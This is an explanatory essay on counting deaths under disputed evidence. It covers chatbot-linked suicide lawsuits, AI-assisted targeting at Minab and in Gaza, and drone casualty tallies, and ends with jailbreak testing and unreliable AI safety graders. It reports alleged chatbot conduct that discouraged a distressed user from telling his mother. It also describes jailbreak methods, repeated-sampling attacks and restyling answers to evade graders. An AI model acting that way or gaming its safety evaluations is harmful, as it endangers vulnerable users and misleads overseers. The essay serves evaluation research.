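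The editors' rules make these cases fairly easy to record. Under the Atherton and McGregor guide, editors look for consequences such as reliance on a chatbot's answer, repeated harmful interaction or psychological injury, because a false or offensive answer alone does not count as an incident. A complaint that quotes months of messages would usually meet that standard. If the parties settle without an admission, editors keep describing the wrongdoing as alleged, so Garcia's claims would stay in the database as allegations indefinitely.

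To judge whether chatbots cause suicides, a researcher would also need to know how many users would have died by suicide without them. According to the World Health Organization, about nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If 100 million people used a chatbot and died at that rate, about 9,000 would die by suicide each year, or more than 170 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would have talked to it recently, and some would have told it about their distress. A few such cases in the press are therefore no evidence that the chatbot raised the rate.

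The same arithmetic also makes a real effect hard to detect. With 9,000 expected deaths, chance alone would often move the yearly total up or down by 100 or more. If the chatbot caused 100 deaths, a researcher with a perfect list of users and deaths might still miss them. If it also talked 100 other people out of suicide, the total would not change, although 100 families would have a legitimate complaint.

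Comparing users with non-users would not show whether a chatbot causes self-harm either, because people in distress may be more likely to confide in one. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning in their conversations, but these estimates cannot show what caused the planning. A better comparison would be between versions of the product. If a company gave a new version to a random half of its users, any later difference in self-harm between the halves, beyond what chance would produce, would be due to the version. To measure that difference, the company would need to link accounts to medical or death records, which raises privacy problems.

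The transcript is usually the best evidence of whether a chatbot caused a particular death. It matters whether the person had a plan before the conversations began, whether the chatbot supplied something they had not found elsewhere, and whether it talked them out of telling someone who could have helped. If a boy wrote that he wanted his mother to find out and the chatbot advised against it, that exchange would be much stronger evidence of causation than the number of hours he spent online.

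Whether a death counts as caused by AI also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. OpenAI's point about earlier suicidal thoughts concerns what would have happened with no chatbot. The families' lawyers mostly argue that the product was defective, which suggests a comparison with a safer chatbot, such as one that ended the conversation and alerted a parent. Anyone counting deaths "caused by AI" would have to say which comparison they use, because the same person might have died without any chatbot but survived with a safer one.

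### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

The published death tolls for the Minab school strike are fairly close together. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gave more than 150. The Iranian state broadcaster PressTV gave 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gave over 170, and Lawfare gave at least 175. Some reports give about 120, but that figure counts only children, so it is consistent with the others.

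It also became clear within two weeks who had fired. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, although Donald Trump had blamed Iran. The school had once been part of the Iranian base next to it, which US forces were attacking. Officers at Central Command had worked out the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Just Security notes that the block still contained buildings used by the Revolutionary Guards' navy, which were a lawful target.

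The AI's role is much less clear. The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets and weapons. Maven reportedly worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

People suspected AI before there was much evidence. Albergotti and Lawfare both link this to a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had put Claude in the news shortly before the strike. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, blamed humans. Officials told the Washington Post (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. But according to Futurism, the military was also looking into whether AI models had been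 at fault.

The strongest evidence implicating the AI came in September, when Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. As summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), officials involved in the review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. But Erfan's headline mentions only AI, as does the headline of International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Someone compiling a tally from headlines would have counted the deaths as caused by AI, but might not have done so after reading the articles.

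Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). His answer is plausible, because a company whose model runs on a customer's classified network may be unable to see how the customer uses it. It also means that Anthropic could not settle the question. The Pentagon could, but it had not released its findings by 26 November.

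On the published evidence, the AI did not create the error. The data listed the building as a military site, so officers working without Maven could have made the same mistake. Officers made comparable mistakes before the military used large language models such as Claude for targeting. Lawfare cites a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

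The better argument for blaming AI is that it removed time when someone might have caught the error. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI turned faulty intelligence into decisions faster and on a larger scale, and left fewer opportunities to verify it. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. Analysts preparing 50 targets would have been more likely to find that note than analysts preparing 1,000.

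This seems plausible but unproven. A base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy might have been among the first targets in any war plan, even one made slowly, and the Pentagon had also cut the staff who check for civilians. Some targeting experts draw the opposite lesson. According to The Decoder, they told the Los Angeles Times that an automated check against public maps could have flagged such sites for human review. If so, the children died partly because the military used too little AI, or used it for the wrong job, and no database has a category for such deaths.

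### How the databases recorded Minab

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* lists at least 150 civilians killed in a strike and describes an AI-enabled system as "reportedly implicated". One of its two attached articles, a Guardian piece, argues that AI got the blame for something more worrying. Under a strict but-for test, the strike belongs in the database only if it would have gone differently without Maven, which nobody outside the Pentagon can yet show. The database's editors included it with cautious wording, and under their guide they should reclassify or remove a record if later reporting no longer supports the AI's involvement.

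The same page carries the MIT tracker's machine-made labels, which give "AI" as the main cause presented in the reports. A researcher who downloaded the labels without the description would find the strike recorded as caused by AI, with no sign of a dispute.

The OECD monitor has at least four entries that cover the strike:

| Date of entry | Deaths given | AI system named | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
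| 13 March 2026 | Over 175 | Maven | Incident |
| 18 March 2026 | 165–180 | Claude | Hazard |
| 14 April 2026 | No figure | Maven | Incident |
| 9 June 2026 | About 120 children | Claude | Incident |

The strike appears more than once because the monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that articles published later are likely to become separate events. Adding up the lowest figures in these entries would give at least 460 deaths from a strike that killed fewer than half that number.

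The OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), the entry of 18 March, states that an AI system, reportedly Claude, "caused a fatal targeting error". Yet the entry is labelled a "hazard", with the explanation that no harm has occurred. The label probably comes from the six articles grouped under the entry. Most were about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and only one described the strike as harm that AI had caused. Although the summary was about the dead children, the model labelled three of the six articles hazards, so "hazard" won the vote.

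The other entries show how low the models' threshold was for attributing harm to AI. The model classified the June entry, the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), as an "incident" despite the uncertainty in its own explanation about how the military had used Claude. In the March entry that names Maven, the OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), the model classified speeding up and informing human decisions as a direct contribution to the harm. By that standard, almost any death in a war fought with Maven would count.

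### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The sources said the army approved the system for wide use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found it right about 90 per cent of the time. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

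The army denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that analysts used to cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The army's and the officers' accounts differ on whether a machine judged who was a militant. They could be partly compatible if analysts were required to check each name but many hardly did, as the officers described.

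If the sample was representative, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The 90 per cent figure measured whether a person was linked to Hamas, which governed Gaza as well as running an armed force, so someone correctly marked as linked could still be a civilian under the law of war. The officers said the system sometimes marked police and civil defence workers because their communications resembled those of fighters.

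The error rate also excludes bystanders. The same sources said that early in the war the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. If such a strike killed the right man and 15 of his neighbours, it would not count as an error. Most of the civilian deaths in strikes based on Lavender could therefore have come from cases where the system identified the target correctly.

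Whether those deaths count as caused by AI depends on what the army would have done without it. The officers said that the army had previously singled out only senior commanders in this way, because investigating each person took so long. If that is right, many strikes would not have happened without Lavender, and the case for saying it caused deaths is stronger than at Minab, where a single error in the data might have led to the same strike even without AI. But nobody outside the army can say which strikes those were. The OECD's definition also covers injury to any person, with no exception for combatants, so a literal reading would include every fighter killed.

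### What the default does to a total

The default has a large effect even on a short list, such as the six suicides in the lawsuits above (Setzer, Raine and the four from November 2025) and the strike on Minab, with 150 to 180 deaths. The defendants in each case dispute that AI was to blame.

| Rule for disputed cases | Chatbot deaths | Minab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them all | 6 | 150–180 | 156–186 |
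| Leave them all out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter each as zero to the highest figure | 0–6 | 0–180 | 0–186 |
| Count lawsuits, leave out Minab | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The first two rules would both produce misleading headlines. Counting every disputed case would treat allegations as findings, and a single air strike would make up about 96 per cent of the total. Excluding every disputed case would bring the total to zero, which many readers would take as evidence that AI is safe. It would also reward a company or an army for disputing every case and releasing no information.

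The third rule is the Bureau's 0-X rule. It is honest about the uncertainty, but a range of 0 to 186 tells a reader very little. The Bureau's range for Pakistan was more useful because it had a minimum well above zero, and this list has no such minimum. (Crashes involving self-driving cars might supply one, because investigators can often reconstruct what the software did.)

New America's "unknown" column is probably a better model. A tally could list deaths in which an AI system was certainly involved, and separately list those with good evidence that the person would otherwise have lived. The six suicides would go in the first list, because nobody disputes that these people had talked to the chatbots, and some might move to the second as courts examined the transcripts. Minab would need a note even in the first list, since Maven's use in the campaign is well documented but Claude's part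 in this strike is not. Lavender would have no number in either list until someone published a count of deaths from the strikes it helped to select, which could well be larger than all the other numbers combined.

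## How conflicting reports become one number

With a clear rule for unidentified people, a researcher still has to decide which reports to believe. Several outlets usually covered the same drone strike, and they often disagreed about how many people had died, who they were and what the missile had hit. In 2012 Grut and Shah measured how much the three private tallies' totals depended on which of those reports were used. For every strike reported in Pakistan in 2011, they read the articles the tallies had cited and recounted the dead.

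### The Columbia recount of 2011

Grut and Shah used the tallies' own sources, and searched for a replacement only if a link was dead and the missing article seemed to have supplied a tally's highest or lowest figure. For each strike they recorded the lowest and highest number of deaths in any of the articles. They dropped a number only if it was an obvious typing error or a later report had clearly replaced it. If they had doubts about a source, they used zero as the minimum.

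They entered disputed deaths as both possible civilians and possible militants, so their civilian and militant columns don't add up to their totals. Their minimums for the year were 72 civilians and 330 militants, or 402 people, while their minimum for all deaths was 456. The status of the other 54 was unclear from the reports.

They also graded the evidence about who each person was. They called an identification strong if it had a published name or field work by the Bureau or the Associated Press (AP) behind it. They called it medium if different kinds of source agreed, such as an official and a local resident, and weak if it had a single source.

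The table compares their results with the tallies' figures for 2011 as they stood in 2012.

| Count for 2011 | People killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Grut and Shah | 456–661 | 72–155 |
| The Bureau | 473–663 | 68–157 |
| Long War Journal | 435 | 30 |
| New America | 366–599 | 3–9 |

New America's minimum for all deaths was 20 per cent below the recount's, but its minimum for civilians was 96 per cent below. (Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Counting the bodies in the Pakistani drone campaign* calls this an underestimate of 2,300 per cent, which is impossible. Grut and Shah had written that their own figure was 2,300 per cent higher.)

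The close match with the Bureau is good evidence that the Bureau faithfully recorded what its sources reported, but weak evidence that those sources were right. The Bureau usually cited the most articles, so the pooled list of sources was probably in large part the Bureau's own. Both teams also used zero as the minimum for disputed civilian deaths, and they discussed individual strikes during the study, which led each to change some of its figures.

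### Why the same strikes produced different counts

The tallies are based on different numbers of reports, as with the strike of 30 October 2011 that killed the chromite dealer Saeedur Rahman. Anonymous officials said all the dead were militants, while residents said they were civilians and that four of them were chromite miners. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, the Long War Journal used two reports and recorded six dead militants. New America used six reports and recorded three to six "unknown". The Bureau used 12 and recorded four to six dead, four of them civilians. Grut and Shah agreed with the Bureau, and considered the evidence about the remaining two weak.

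Reading more articles does not always bring a researcher closer to the truth, though. If a tally records the lowest and highest figures, an extra report can widen the range but can't narrow it. Suppose three outlets report five, six and seven deaths, which gives a range of five to seven. A fourth report of 12 makes the range five to 12, whether or not that report is accurate. This is one reason the Bureau had the highest upper figures.

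Neither New America nor the Long War Journal used the Bureau's field work, and this sometimes changed the result. The Bureau named six civilians killed in a strike in the village of Dotoi on 6 May 2011. AP later interviewed villagers and found that the strike had killed ten Taliban and six tribesmen. New America's minimum for all of 2011 was three civilians, so it cannot have included those six. The Journal's articles recorded only three civilian deaths that year outside the March attack at Datta Khel, so it cannot have counted them either.

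Such evidence calls for some caution, because the Bureau of Investigative Journalism worked partly with lawyers who represented the families of the dead and wanted to win a case. But anonymous officials also had an interest in the result, and a list of names is much easier to check than an official's description of unnamed militants.

Some figures were out of date. For a strike on 15 June 2011, the Long War Journal relied on a report in the newspaper Dawn that five militants had died. Two days later Dawn identified four civilians among the dead, but the Journal's article still gave the earlier account. Grut and Shah acknowledged that they had the advantage of hindsight, and that a small team recording new strikes may have no time to revisit old ones. It can also be hard to tell whether a later figure is a correction or a conflicting estimate. For at least six strikes, the Bureau treated an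 early figure as replaced, but Grut and Shah kept it.

New America also listed several articles from Pajhwok, an Afghan news agency, that reported civilian deaths, but it did not count those deaths. When it revised its database in 2012, it deleted the references to Pajhwok and still left the deaths out. Its two-outlet rule may have justified not counting the deaths, but deleting the references was harder to justify because readers could no longer see that anyone had reported them.

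### Strikes that a tally left out

A tally can also miss a whole strike. On 26 October 2011 missiles killed 13 to 22 people in a place so remote that the news came out only two days later, when the wounded reached a hospital. New America did not list the strike until Grut and Shah pointed it out.

New America listed both strikes of 11 July 2011, but its minimum seems to have covered only one. According to reports, at least five people died in one strike and at least ten in the other, so the minimum for the day should have been 15. New America gave seven, which it took from a BBC report that mentioned only one of the strikes. A strike's absence from an outlet's coverage is poor evidence that it didn't happen, since few outlets covered every strike.

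The omission with the largest effect was the October 2006 attack on a religious school in Bajaur, which killed at least 81 people. In July 2012 New America's database still carried the comment "Noted here for the record but not included in above fatality totals", because Pakistan's army had claimed the attack. Excluding it was reasonable in 2006, but the Bureau of Investigative Journalism argued that the evidence had long since changed. By August 2011 both an aide to Pervez Musharraf and Asad Durrani, a former head of the ISI, had said that the United States was responsible. Pakistani newspapers had also published the name, age and home village of every child reported killed, although some people dispute the total of 69.

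New America left the Bajaur strike out of its total, which removed more deaths than the 72 civilians in Grut and Shah's minimum for all of 2011. A reader who saw only the totals would not have known that one strike, with an unusually detailed list of victims, could change them so much.

### Datta Khel, 17 March 2011

The tallies disagreed most about a strike at Datta Khel, in North Waziristan, that killed several dozen men at a bus depot. The men were holding a jirga, a council at which elders settle local disputes, about a chromite mine, and tribal leaders, government officials and local police were there. Airwars reports that the men were sitting in two large circles when the first missile struck one of the circles at about 10.45 in the morning. The Pakistani military commander in Waziristan, Brigadier Abdullah Dogar, later said that the army had known about the meeting for ten days.

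The first reports were quite different. In the Agence France-Presse wire story *Death toll up to 24 in NW Pakistan drone strike* (2011), a security official said that missiles had hit a house where militants trained and that people had recovered 24 bodies from the debris. Officials said all the dead were militants.

Long War Journal's *US Predators strike again in al Qaeda stronghold of Datta Khel* (2011) shows how confused the reporting was that day. Geo News reported 14 dead militants, Al Jazeera reported 35 dead Taliban fighters, and Dawn and Reuters reported 22 to 25 dead without saying who they were. The article also quotes two of Pakistan's most senior officials, who contradicted the unnamed Pakistani officials. The governor of the neighbouring province said the strike had killed elders and tribal policemen at a jirga, and the army chief called it a "senseless attack" on peaceful citizens.

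The governor and the army chief could gain by criticising the United States. The day before the strike, Pakistan had released Raymond Davis, a CIA contractor who had shot two men dead in Lahore, and the release was likely to anger many Pakistanis. But later investigations largely supported both leaders. AP found that 42 people had died, of whom four appeared to be Taliban and 38 were civilians or tribal police. Gul Ahmed, a local farmer, told AP that he had seen 42 caskets at the funeral, and he gave the victims' names. According to an internal Pakistani government record, 41 people had died, and officials feared that all were local tribesmen.

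Forensic Architecture's *Drone Strikes on a Jirga in Datta Khel* (2013), a reconstruction by a London research group, reports at least 43 civilian deaths. The group compared witnesses' statements with satellite images from before and after the strike. It had few other ways to check the statements, because the missiles had landed on open ground and left little damage visible by satellite. Researchers from the Bureau worked on the reconstruction, so it was not fully independent of the Bureau's count.

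| Source | People killed | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Pakistani officials, quoted by AFP | 24 | All militants |
| Long War Journal, article | 14–35 | Accounts differ |
| Long War Journal, yearly chart | – | About 27 civilians (inferred) |
| The Bureau, July 2011 | – | 19 named civilians |
| AP, February 2012 | 42 | 38 civilians or tribal police, 4 Taliban |
| New America, August 2012 | – | At most 9 civilians, with others "unknown" |
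| Grut and Shah, October 2012 | – | At least 24 civilians, some militants |
| Forensic Architecture, 2013 | At least 43 | Civilians |
| Airwars, 2026 | Up to 50 | Up to 38 civilians |

The Journal's chart showed 30 civilian deaths for 2011, and its articles on all the other strikes that year add up to three. Bill Roggio must therefore have counted about 27 civilians at Datta Khel, unless he had changed another entry without saying so. He didn't publish his reasons, but his judgement produced a count much closer to AP's 38 than New America's rules did.

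New America's maximum for the whole year was nine, so its figure for this strike could not have exceeded nine. Grut and Shah thought "unknown" was a sound category in general but that New America had misused it here. New America listed only officials as the original sources for the strike. In the same body of reports, Grut and Shah found six named Pakistani officials, the Taliban, two named residents, several unnamed residents, court papers and the Bureau's field work.

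US officials continued to insist that all the dead were militants. They also told AP that the total was about half what the villagers said, based on the number of people visible on video before and during the attack. Their figure deserves some weight, because it may be easier to count seated men on video than to count the dead after an explosion. The number of caskets may also differ from the number of dead, since one man who reached the site told the legal charity Reprieve that he had put body parts in different boxes and used the boxes as coffins. Gul Ahmed's list of names is better evidence.

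However, video could not show who the men were. An American official described them as "heavily armed" and said they had behaved like militants linked to al-Qaeda, but the tribal police at the meeting carried weapons for their job. The Pakistani officials who first reported 24 dead militants also described a ruined house, though the men had been sitting in the open, which was much easier to see than who they were.

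Taliban sources gave a figure between the two sides' claims, telling the Express Tribune that 12 of the 26 dead were their members. Knowing the victims' names doesn't always establish who was a civilian. Airwars lists 33 identified victims and says all its sources called them civilians, but the list includes a man whom some sources called a local militant and others called the leaseholder of the mine.

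### Why several reports may amount to one

New America's rule treated two reports of "militants" as better evidence than one. How much better depends on where the reporters got their information. Suppose an informant wrongly describes the dead as militants after one strike in five. If three outlets each have their own informant, and the informants make their mistakes independently, all three outlets will be wrong about only one strike in 125. If they all quote the same official, they will all be wrong about one strike in five, which is exactly as often as a single outlet would be. (AI models that grade other models' answers can share errors in the same way.)

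Informants may also repeat each other. The AFP story on Datta Khel quoted a security official in Peshawar, and an intelligence official in Miranshah confirmed the new toll, but both might have been reading the same message from the field. A researcher who counted them as two sources would have become more confident in an account that was probably wrong.

The Stanford and NYU check suggests that this was a common problem, since unnamed officials were the only source for militant deaths in 74 per cent of New America's articles. In the pooled reports that Grut and Shah used for 2011, such officials were the only source for 30 to 38 per cent of the reported militants. The two results cover different years, and one counts articles while the other counts people. Pooling probably explains part of the difference, because when one article quotes only an official, another on the same strike may quote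 a resident.

Editors also removed some disagreements before a tally's staff saw them. International outlets often relied on several stringers for a single story. Grut and Shah write that if one stringer found evidence of civilian deaths and three or four did not, the outlet would ordinarily not mention the possibility that civilians had died. New America then required a second outlet to report the deaths. A true report could therefore fail both tests because only one person had reached the right witness.

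All this makes the officials' label poorly supported, but not necessarily false. AP's reporter interviewed more than 80 people about ten major strikes and found that most of the dead were militants, according to the blog Informed Comment (2012). Center for Public Integrity's *New light on Pakistani drone wars death toll*, which carries AP's report, says that strikes were killing far fewer civilians than many Pakistanis were led to believe. An official who called everyone killed in those ten strikes a militant would have been right about most of them. The ten strikes were among the deadliest of the period, so the share of militants may have differed in smaller ones.

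The strike at Dotoi is a better example of confirmation because the Bureau and AP investigated it separately and both found that six of the dead were not militants. Some of the same villagers may have spoken to both, but at least each organisation had gone back to people near the scene, whereas ten newspapers printing one official's statement would have added no new evidence.

### Objections to the recount

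Grut and Shah counted credible reports of civilian deaths, and wrote that their figures did not reliably indicate how many civilians had died. Their recount missed deaths that nobody reported and could include deaths that a newspaper invented. They also relied on mostly English-language sources because they lacked the resources to check the Urdu reports used by three Pakistani groups that kept their own tallies.

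A wide pool of sources will usually contain some false reports. Villagers could be mistaken, and militants sometimes moved bodies to hide who had died. Misreadings can also raise a maximum. Airwars says that up to 50 people died at Datta Khel, but its own text gives 50 as the size of the gathering, and some of those men survived. The summary describes the dead as "possibly all civilians", while the entry later gives up to 38 civilian deaths. Someone who copied only the summary could report 50 dead civilians, more than any investigation found.

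The grade "strong" also did not guarantee that anyone had confirmed the person's status. Of the 56 civilians with strong identifications, field work had confirmed the status of 16, while the other 40 had only a published name. Grut and Shah acknowledged that some reports gave only the name of an otherwise unknown person. A name lets someone else investigate, but it does not show whether the person fought. By contrast, field work had confirmed the status of 71 of the 105 strongly identified militants, and the other 34 were identified by name. Even the names of well-known militants could mislead, because newspapers had several times reported the death of Hakimullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, while he was still alive.

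Grut and Shah classed 78 per cent of the minimum civilian count as strongly identified, compared with 32 per cent for militants. This result depends heavily on giving names the same weight as investigations, and the press seldom named ordinary fighters. If Grut and Shah had required confirmation on the ground, the share would have been about 22 per cent for both groups.

Singh preferred the methods of the Bureau and the Columbia team because they used the most information, but she pointed out that they gave the least useful answers. She calculated from the recount that civilians made up between 11 and 34 per cent of the dead. The recount is more informative than that range suggests. She got the top figure by dividing the highest number of civilians, 155, by the lowest number of deaths, 456, but a report of extra civilian deaths will often raise both numbers. Dividing the lowest number of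 civilians by the lowest number of deaths, and the highest by the highest, gives 16 to 23 per cent, though the true share could still lie outside that range.

Singh proposed treating the overlap between the counts as common ground, and suggested a civilian share of 8 to 17 per cent for 2011. But the ranges she gives for New America, the Bureau and the recount overlap only from 11 to 17 per cent. Overlap is useful evidence only if each range is likely to contain the true share. These counts used many of the same articles, so their ranges could overlap and still all be wrong.

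### How the 2011 figures changed

The figures for 2011 kept changing long after the year had ended. In March 2012 New America said that civilians were 7 per cent of those killed in 2011, and in June it said 5.5 per cent. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism could not reproduce either figure from the published data. New America's database then had no column for civilians and put everyone who was not a militant under "others", at least 16 people for the year. In late August New America replaced that column with "civilian" and "unknown", which gave a figure of three to nine civilians, or about 1 per cent of the dead.

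New America declined to discuss the findings with Grut and Shah but asked for a written copy. According to Singh, its corrected figure for 2011 was 57 to 65 civilians as of July 2013, with another 32 to 37 people listed as unknown.

The Bureau's minimum, by contrast, fell. In July 2012 the Bureau gave 75 to 127 civilian deaths for 2011. That autumn, Grut and Shah added up its entries and got 68 to 157, and by July 2013 the Bureau gave 52 to 146. New America's minimum was now higher than the Bureau's, and its whole range lay inside the Bureau's, though the two ranges had been far apart a year earlier.

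This is encouraging because it suggests that much of the disagreement came from mistakes people could find and correct. New America reached a similar result without adopting the Bureau's rules. But Grut and Shah recounted only one year. The two ranges for 2010, when there were far more strikes, are still far apart in the final data, and a strike-by-strike recount might have closed much of that gap too.

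## Scoring AI models when the graders disagree

Like the people who compiled the drone tallies, researchers who test AI models for harmful behaviour have to publish a number even when judges disagree about the same event. In an AI test, though, the event is a saved piece of text or a log of what a program did, so anyone with the file can judge it again. This lets researchers measure how much a result depends on who judged it. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, the results depended heavily on the judges.

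### How a test produces a rate

Suppose a company wants to know how often its model helps with dangerous requests. Testers collect requests, send them to the model, save the answers and define what counts as a harmful answer. Graders, who may be people or other AI models, apply that definition to each answer, and a rule combines their verdicts into one result per request. The published rate is the share of requests with a harmful result. Testers often disguise the requests to get past the model's safeguards, a practice called jailbreaking, and the share is then called an "attack success rate".

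| Step | AI test | Casualty tally |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Requests or tasks that testers choose | Strikes that reporters heard about |
| Record | Saved answers and logs | News reports, witnesses, a few field investigations |
| Definition | What counts as harmful or as cheating | Who counts as a civilian |
| Graders | People or AI models | Officials, reporters and the tally's staff |
| Combining rule | Majority vote, or any one harmful answer in many attempts | The two-source rule, or a range from zero to the highest report |

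Testing an AI model differs from counting drone strike deaths in some important ways. Testers know exactly how many cases they ran, and they can keep the whole record and run the test again, whereas every tally missed the strikes that nobody reported. But the tallies counted real deaths, while a test measures how a model responds to requests that testers made up, which may be a poor guide to how it harms its users.

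A full record helps outsiders only if testers publish it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaking studies often defined their success rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of the code they released. The existing logs had too little detail to reanalyse, so the team ran its own experiments.

They also found problems with the requests themselves. One large comparison used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one of them merely asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if the model had complied. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The comparison had reported success rates above 80 per cent in that category for two OpenAI models. Even a perfect grader could not have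 made that figure reliable, because most of the requests didn't test what they were meant to.

### One success in 392 attempts

Testers can rerun an AI test, which creates a problem that the casualty tallies never had. AI models usually vary their answers, so a tester can send the same request many times and count a success if any answer is harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that tested two jailbreaks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The study's researchers reported a success rate of 89 per cent for their own jailbreak and 31 per cent for a rival one. They graded one answer per request for the rival, but for their own method they generated 392 answers per request and graded the most promising. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 100 attempts, 392 attempts will produce at least one about 98 per cent of the time.

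To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent a version of Llama 2 the 160 requests undisguised, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random. Their grader flagged at least one answer for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier comparison had scored 88 per cent on the same model, with a different grader.

Either way of counting can be reasonable. Someone trying to build a weapon can ask hundreds of times, so "at least once" may be the right measure of that danger, while the result of a single attempt better reflects what an ordinary user will see. But readers can't interpret the rate without knowing the number of attempts.

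### The same answers under different graders

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) had four AI graders score 596 saved answers that people had already labelled. One grader was a classifier trained for this job, which came from a set of safety tests called HarmBench. The others were small general-purpose models with short instructions. The shares in this table follow from the error rates Gao reports. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that a grader catches, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it clears.

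| Grader | Answers called harmful | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 45% | – | – |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 97% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 65% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 17% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 6% | 99% |

So a developer could have reported a harm rate of 3 per cent or 53 per cent for the same answers. The lowest figures probably make AI graders in general look worse than they are, since these were small models and Gao did not tune their instructions. The classifier is closer to what a careful tester might use. It agreed with people on 90 per cent of the answers but still put the rate about eight points too high.

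The same classifier did much worse on harder material. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) attacked four open models with five methods and used an AI grader to select answers it rated harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of those answers on a five-point scale and rated 1,437 (22 per cent) harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. The team also tested four other AI graders, including the HarmBench classifier, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, these graders did little better than chance. For undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45 per cent of one model's answers and 58 per cent of another's.

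That result makes AI graders look worse than they are in ordinary use. The sample included only answers that one AI grader had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals. But testers who generate thousands of answers and keep the ones a grader flags end up with a similar sample. One of the five methods, Best-of-N, tries many small variations of a request. On one of the models, it had the highest success rate before the team corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

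A grader's errors can also depend on how a model writes. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that small changes, such as to the style of the answers, could raise a grader's miss rate for harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. A company could therefore make its model look safer by changing the tone of the model's answers.

Some disagreement comes more from how harm is defined than from mistakes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that AI graders were better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Whether pension advice is unsafe may depend on who asked and where they live. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to judge whether the model had tried to comply, so instructions that would never work still counted as harmful. Someone measuring practical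 danger could exclude those instructions and get a lower harm rate from the same answers.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

If testers know how often a grader is wrong, they can correct its rate. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI graders:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

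The observed rate includes both the harmful answers that the grader catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The formula subtracts the expected false flags and then adjusts for the harmful answers the grader missed.

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 80 of 1,000 answers, or 8 per cent. The formula gives 0.03 divided by 0.75, so an estimated 4 per cent of the answers are harmful. If 40 answers are harmful, the grader catches 32 of them and wrongly flags 48 of the 960 harmless ones. Together these make up the 80 flagged answers, most of which are harmless.

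If the specificity is 0.93, the estimate falls to about 1.4 per cent. At 0.92 it is zero, and below that the formula gives a negative rate, which means chance or a wrong error rate has distorted the result. Sensitivity matters much less in this example. If it were 0.60, with specificity at 0.95, the estimate would rise only from 4 to 5.5 per cent.

Testers therefore need to know the specificity very precisely when the behaviour is rare, and they can measure it only by having people label a sample of answers. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, a check on 100 harmless and 100 harmful answers would leave a margin of about 5.9 points either side of the 4 per cent. Checking 1,000 harmless answers would cut the margin to about 2.9 points, but testers probably chose an AI grader to avoid that much human labelling.

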